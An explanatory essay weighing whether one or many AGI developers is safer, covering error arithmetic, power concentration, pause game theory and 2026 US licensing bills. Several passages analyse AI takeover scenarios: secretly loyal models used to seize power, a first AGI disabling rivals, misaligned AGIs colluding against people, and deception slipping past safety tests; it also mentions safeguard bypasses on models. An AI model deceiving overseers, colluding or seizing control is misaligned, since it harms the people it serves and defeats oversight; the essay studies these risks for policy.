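*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this problem can arise even when no one is selfish or biased. Each agent in the model wants what is best for everyone, and its estimate of an action's value is as likely to be too high as too low. But if any agent can act alone, the one with the highest estimate decides for everyone. Suppose an action's net harm equals one standard deviation of the agents' errors. A single agent then wrongly goes ahead 16 percent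 of the time, and at least one of five does so 58 percent of the time.

Agents can correct for the curse by acting only when they estimate the action's value to be well above zero. In an example where the true values vary as much as the errors, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations with two agents and 1 with four. A majority vote also works well. Neither remedy suits a race to AGI. The leader's rivals may have held back only because they have no such system yet, so the leader can learn little from their inaction. A developer that lost a vote would have to give up the rewards of being first.

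The formula exaggerates the effect of numbers if developers tend to make the same mistakes. They use similar training methods, hire each other's staff and rely on some of the same outside evaluators. If a standard safety test misses a certain kind of deception, every developer that trusts the test makes the same mistake. The table shows the percentage chance that at least one developer makes a fatal misjudgement. Each developer still has a 5 percent risk, but part of it comes from a mistake that all of them make at once.

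| Part of the risk that all developers share | One developer | Three | Ten | Thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 14 | 40 | 79 |
| Half | 5 | 10 | 25 | 55 |
| Four fifths | 5 | 7 | 14 | 30 |
| All | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No one seems to have measured how much of the risk real developers share. If they share most of it, cutting the number of developers from ten to three would help much less than finding the mistake they have in common.

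A merger could also change the 5 percent risk. A single project with no close rivals might take more time and reduce its risk to 2 percent. It might instead lose its outside critics, and its risk might rise to 15 percent, slightly above the combined risk from three independent developers.

The same arithmetic applies to agreements, because one party can make the whole agreement fail. If each party had an independent 5 percent chance of refusing to sign or breaking its word, an agreement among three would have a 14 percent chance of failing, and an agreement among thirty would have a 79 percent chance. With thirty parties, inspectors would also have ten times as many companies to visit.

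*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the warning against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissenters have often brought progress, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues would presumably have disapproved. But they suspect people remember the successes better than the failures. The objection is a good reason to protect an employee who reveals that a model is dangerous, but a weaker reason to let one company deploy an AGI that others consider unsafe, since nobody may be able to undo the result.

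### Power in a single project

Forethought is very unsure, but thinks a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would control resources that had belonged to several companies, and no rival would have both the skill and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. People outside the project would probably get worse AI services, because a monopoly has less reason to sell its best systems. The project would also be closer to the US government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

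In the worst case, a small group could seize permanent control. The project's leaders might train its models to be secretly loyal to them, then supply the models to the army and the civil service. Experts at a rival company might discover the secret loyalty, but a single project would have no domestic rivals. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a less deliberate route, in which AI improves so quickly that the first project becomes a world government in practice. It also acknowledges that competitors might soon catch up and that existing governments might cope.

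Supporters of a single project can reply that the law could limit it. For example, the law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in media companies, and let many private firms adapt its models and compete to sell them. Forethought doubts that such limits would last, because a government can reverse a policy more easily than it can get rid of several strong competitors. It also asks what would stop a project with that much power from ignoring the rules.

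But having several companies may limit power less than their number suggests if they all answer to one government. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) describes the order that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The Commerce Department required a licence to provide the models to any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both off for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 after 18 days. Three months before the order, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how its models could be used.

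The order reportedly came after Amazon's researchers found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it. Separate companies did examine each other's models here, as Forethought hopes they will. But Amazon, which also builds competing models, helped trigger the shutdown of Anthropic's, and the government took only about a day to order it.

How much concentration of power seems acceptable depends partly on how likely misaligned AI is to take over. Forethought puts that risk below 10 percent. Someone who put it at 50 percent might accept a much more powerful project in return for a modest reduction in that risk. Forethought also thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several.

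### AI systems that check each other

The number of developers might also affect how many AGIs survive. An outcome is unipolar if one actor or system holds the most powerful AI, and multipolar if several do. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for estimating how likely a unipolar outcome is. They tentatively conclude that people would be safer with several superintelligent systems than with one.

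In one thought experiment, each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If a single AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AGIs coexists instead, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people might keep some influence as part of a coalition, as small countries do in international politics.

If each AGI independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 27 percent with three AGIs and 65 percent with ten. More AGIs therefore improve safety only if one aligned system can protect people from several misaligned ones. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a disaster, people are safe only when every system is aligned, and the chance of that falls from 10 percent with one AGI to 0.1 percent with three. Whether one project or many would be safer thus depends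 on whether attack or defence is easier. An engineered pandemic might favour the attacker, but a defender with good AI could repair software flaws before anyone exploited them.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that AGIs might fight long wars in which humans are the civilian casualties. The 90 percent of AGIs that are misaligned might also make a deal with each other at people's expense. Similar training could make the systems either all aligned or all misaligned, and the chance of a good outcome would then be 10 percent regardless of how many there were. Shared mistakes therefore weaken both this argument for many developers and the argument for few.

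A race with several contenders can still end with one AGI, because the first system might disable the others before they are ready. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, this happens if:

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the first AGI needs 30 days to prepare an attack and the second needs 10 days to prepare a defence. If the second is 10 days behind, it is ready on day 20 and survives. If it is 60 days behind, it would not be ready until day 70, after the attack. In one illustration, where lags probably last months and attacks take days, the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92 percent.

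If attacks were that fast, even the short gaps between the leading American companies could be too long for a second AGI to survive. But the basic model assumes that the first AGI always attacks, that an unprepared rival always loses, and that the two can't strike a bargain. Nobody knows how long such an attack would take or whether it is possible.

A careful developer could also help by finding a safety method and sharing it. If each developer had an independent 20 percent chance of discovering a reliable way to align AGI, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 49 percent with three developers and 89 percent with ten. A careful developer might also produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to deceptive systems, which could persuade its rivals to change course. But a company might keep a valuable method secret, and its rivals might doubt that the method worked.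 A single well-run project could also have ten teams try different approaches, though they would all answer to the same managers.

### A wide lead or a small field

Some writers think the length of the lead matters more than the number of rivals. Ten developers who are two years behind put less pressure on the leader than one who is two months behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that a leader may need to delay by, say, six months while AI is rapidly improving itself, to check that the next systems are safe. A leader with a two-year lead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind, so it would almost certainly keep racing.

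Anthropic makes a similar case for an American lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It thinks a close race would make companies skip safety measures and governments avoid regulation, and that safety talks with China would go best if the United States were far ahead. It also doubts that Chinese developers would be careful if they won. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In US government tests that used a common trick to bypass safeguards, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

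An American company would find it hard to slow down alone, even with a lead over China. If OpenAI paused for six months, it might still be ahead of every Chinese developer, but it would fall behind Anthropic and Google. The number of companies in the leading country therefore still matters, unless a common rule slows them all down.

Aschenbrenner expects the United States to use its lead to impose safety rules on other countries, as he thinks it did with nuclear weapons. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the United States lost its monopoly on atomic bombs after four years, and five countries had them by the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

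Critics also argue that trying to get far ahead provokes the race that a lead is supposed to make safer. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner predicts more likely. China would have reason to hurry if it believed the United States wanted enough of an advantage to dominate it. A two-year lead could let a careful winner slow down, but in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model it would also leave other developers little time to prepare a defence, so an ambitious winner could take control.

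Aschenbrenner thinks an arms-control treaty would be unstable because each side would gain too much by breaking it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disagrees. In its model, a side gains W if it wins with a safe AI and loses W if its rival does. Whoever wins, there is a probability q of a disaster that costs each side D. If the rival pauses, a side that also pauses gets nothing, and a side that builds can expect:

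(1 − q)W − qD

This is negative if q is above W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent. When q is below the threshold, each side does better by building, whatever the other does. When q is above it, each side prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to build if it expects the other to build. Game theorists call the second case a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate.

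The difficulty is then for each side to be confident enough that the other will pause. Under the model's payoffs, pausing is better if the chance that the rival will pause is above (1 − q)W/(qD). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side needs to be about 44 percent sure that its rival will pause when q is 20 percent, and 81 percent sure when q is 12 percent. A side that thinks q is below 10 percent will build even if it is certain that its rival will pause.

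This argument makes a pause look more achievable between two governments than among many companies. If a contender is 95 percent sure that each rival will pause, and the rivals decide independently, it can be 90 percent sure that two rivals will both pause, but only 23 percent sure that 29 rivals all will.

### Mergers and joint projects

The most direct way to reduce the number of contenders is to let developers merge. If three contenders have equal chances of being first and two merge, the effective number falls from 3 to 1.8, assuming the merged developer's chance is the sum of the two. If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of making a fatal misjudgement, the risk that at least one does so falls from 14 to 10 percent. If two of thirty equal contenders merge, the effective number falls only to about 28 and the risk from 79 to 77 percent. A merger between two of three contenders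 therefore matters far more for safety and for the concentration of power, and competition authorities would be much more likely to object to it.

Some people expect that only one project will eventually remain because training costs keep rising. Forethought replies that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, a second developer can take half the market and still make money. Rising costs could therefore reduce thirty contenders to a few without leaving only one.

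A national project would go further than a private merger. If three contenders were all in one country, its government could put them under one management. Forethought suggests that, to limit its power, the project might do only the initial training and the safety tests, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. With thirty contenders, many would probably be abroad, and people who disliked the project could start new companies there. The government would then have to control chips as well as companies, and foreign rivals could still race to build AGI.

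An international project could include some of those rivals. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* comes with a draft treaty in plain English. In an interview about this work, Forethought's Rose Hadshar discusses a project modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to share communications satellites. The project would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure and might start as a US-led coalition.

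If there were three contenders, a joint project might need agreement only from the United States and China, although they are especially unlikely to trust each other. If there were thirty in many countries, the project would need voting rules that both large and small members accepted, and any capable country left out would have a reason to continue on its own.

### A public laboratory and open release

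A government could instead add a cautious contender, such as a public laboratory that publishes its safety research. Formal models differ on whether an extra competitor would make the others more careful. If the laboratory joined three private contenders and had the same independent 5 percent risk as each of them, it would raise the total risk from 14 to 19 percent, so it would need to make the others considerably safer to be worthwhile. It could avoid most of this added risk by staying slightly behind the frontier, and would still have the staff and chips to check the leaders' claims. With thirty contenders, the laboratory would add only about one percentage point, but it would have far more companies to check and persuade.

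Open release of a model's weights lets more people run a powerful model but adds few contenders to develop AGI first, because someone with a copy usually lacks the chips to build a better model. If three companies lead, open release could multiply the number of people who could make a fatal mistake without changing who is likely to be first. If thirty developers already have similar systems, one more release makes less difference. In both cases, open release weakens monopoly power, but nobody can recall the weights if the model proves dangerous.

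Forethought suggests a middle option that would require the leader to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as chips. If it grew tenfold a year, the buyers would start about a year behind. The rule would change little among three close rivals until one pulled far ahead, but if there were thirty developers, it would help the weaker ones immediately and also give many more people the means to cause harm.

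### Exemptions from competition law

Companies could get some of the benefits of a merger by cooperating on safety while staying separate, but antitrust law might forbid rivals to agree on a slowdown. Lawmakers could exempt such agreements. In July, Sen. Schiff's office (2026) announced a much narrower bill that would let AI developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, which is far less sensitive than agreeing on how fast to develop new models. The bill includes protections against anti-competitive behaviour.

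With an antitrust exemption, three companies could easily agree to slow down, but they could also easily fix prices, since the people who meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices. Thirty companies would find it harder to keep a price agreement secret, but also harder to maintain a slowdown. A legal limit on the pace of development would avoid most of this problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other.

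### Licensing and the bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before it released an advanced model.
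- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies used them internally. Regulators could limit how fast capabilities grew, and could require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

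MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports Schiff's view that voluntary limits are hard to sustain because careful companies risk falling behind. A licence addresses this by imposing the same conditions on every company. But the MONITOR Act's licence mainly governs releasing models, so a company could still race to build them for its own use. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of development.

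With three contenders, government evaluators could work inside every company. But those companies would employ many of the people who understood the models best, which would help them influence the rules. With thirty, the regulator would probably need help from independent testers, as the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts propose, and one lenient tester could let a dangerous model through. An expensive licence might also drive many of the thirty out of business.

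Size thresholds can protect small companies from such costs. Anthropic's proposal covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, had several levels. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to report on it. Only those that also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have needed annual audits.

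If there were three giant contenders, either spending threshold would probably cover all of them. If there were thirty, a developer that found a much cheaper route to AGI could stay below the threshold, and that developer might be the newcomer with the least safety experience.

A proposal by Representative Pramila Jayapal would affect the number of contenders more directly. It would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to obtain a charter from Congress, bar any company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and ban cross-ownership between companies (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Google might therefore have to separate DeepMind from its data centres, and Google and Amazon might have to sell their shares in Anthropic. Developers would become more independent of their suppliers, but DeepMind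 would lose its privileged access to chips. Congress could consider each charter carefully if there were three contenders, but with thirty the approvals could become a bottleneck that favoured companies with the best political connections.

Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the government already has something close to a licensing system but has not published the framework. Five Democratic senators complained that unpredictable restrictions encourage customers to switch to Chinese open-weight models (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). Rasser wants a permanent agency with published procedures and safeguards against industry influence. He argues that without such a process, companies' unverified claims have more influence on the government.

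American licences do not bind developers in China. On 30 November Amodei proposed that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. If every American company had to wait, their order would stay roughly the same. But three 90-day waits would total about nine months, the upper end of Chinese developers' lag behind American ones in early 2026, although Chinese developers would also have fewer new American models to copy. Representative Greg Casar considers slower development insufficient and wants to ban superintelligence.

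Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that he has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, limits on the pace of development could start in mid-2028, but the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. The Commerce secretary's power to halt a dangerous model, however, would begin almost immediately.
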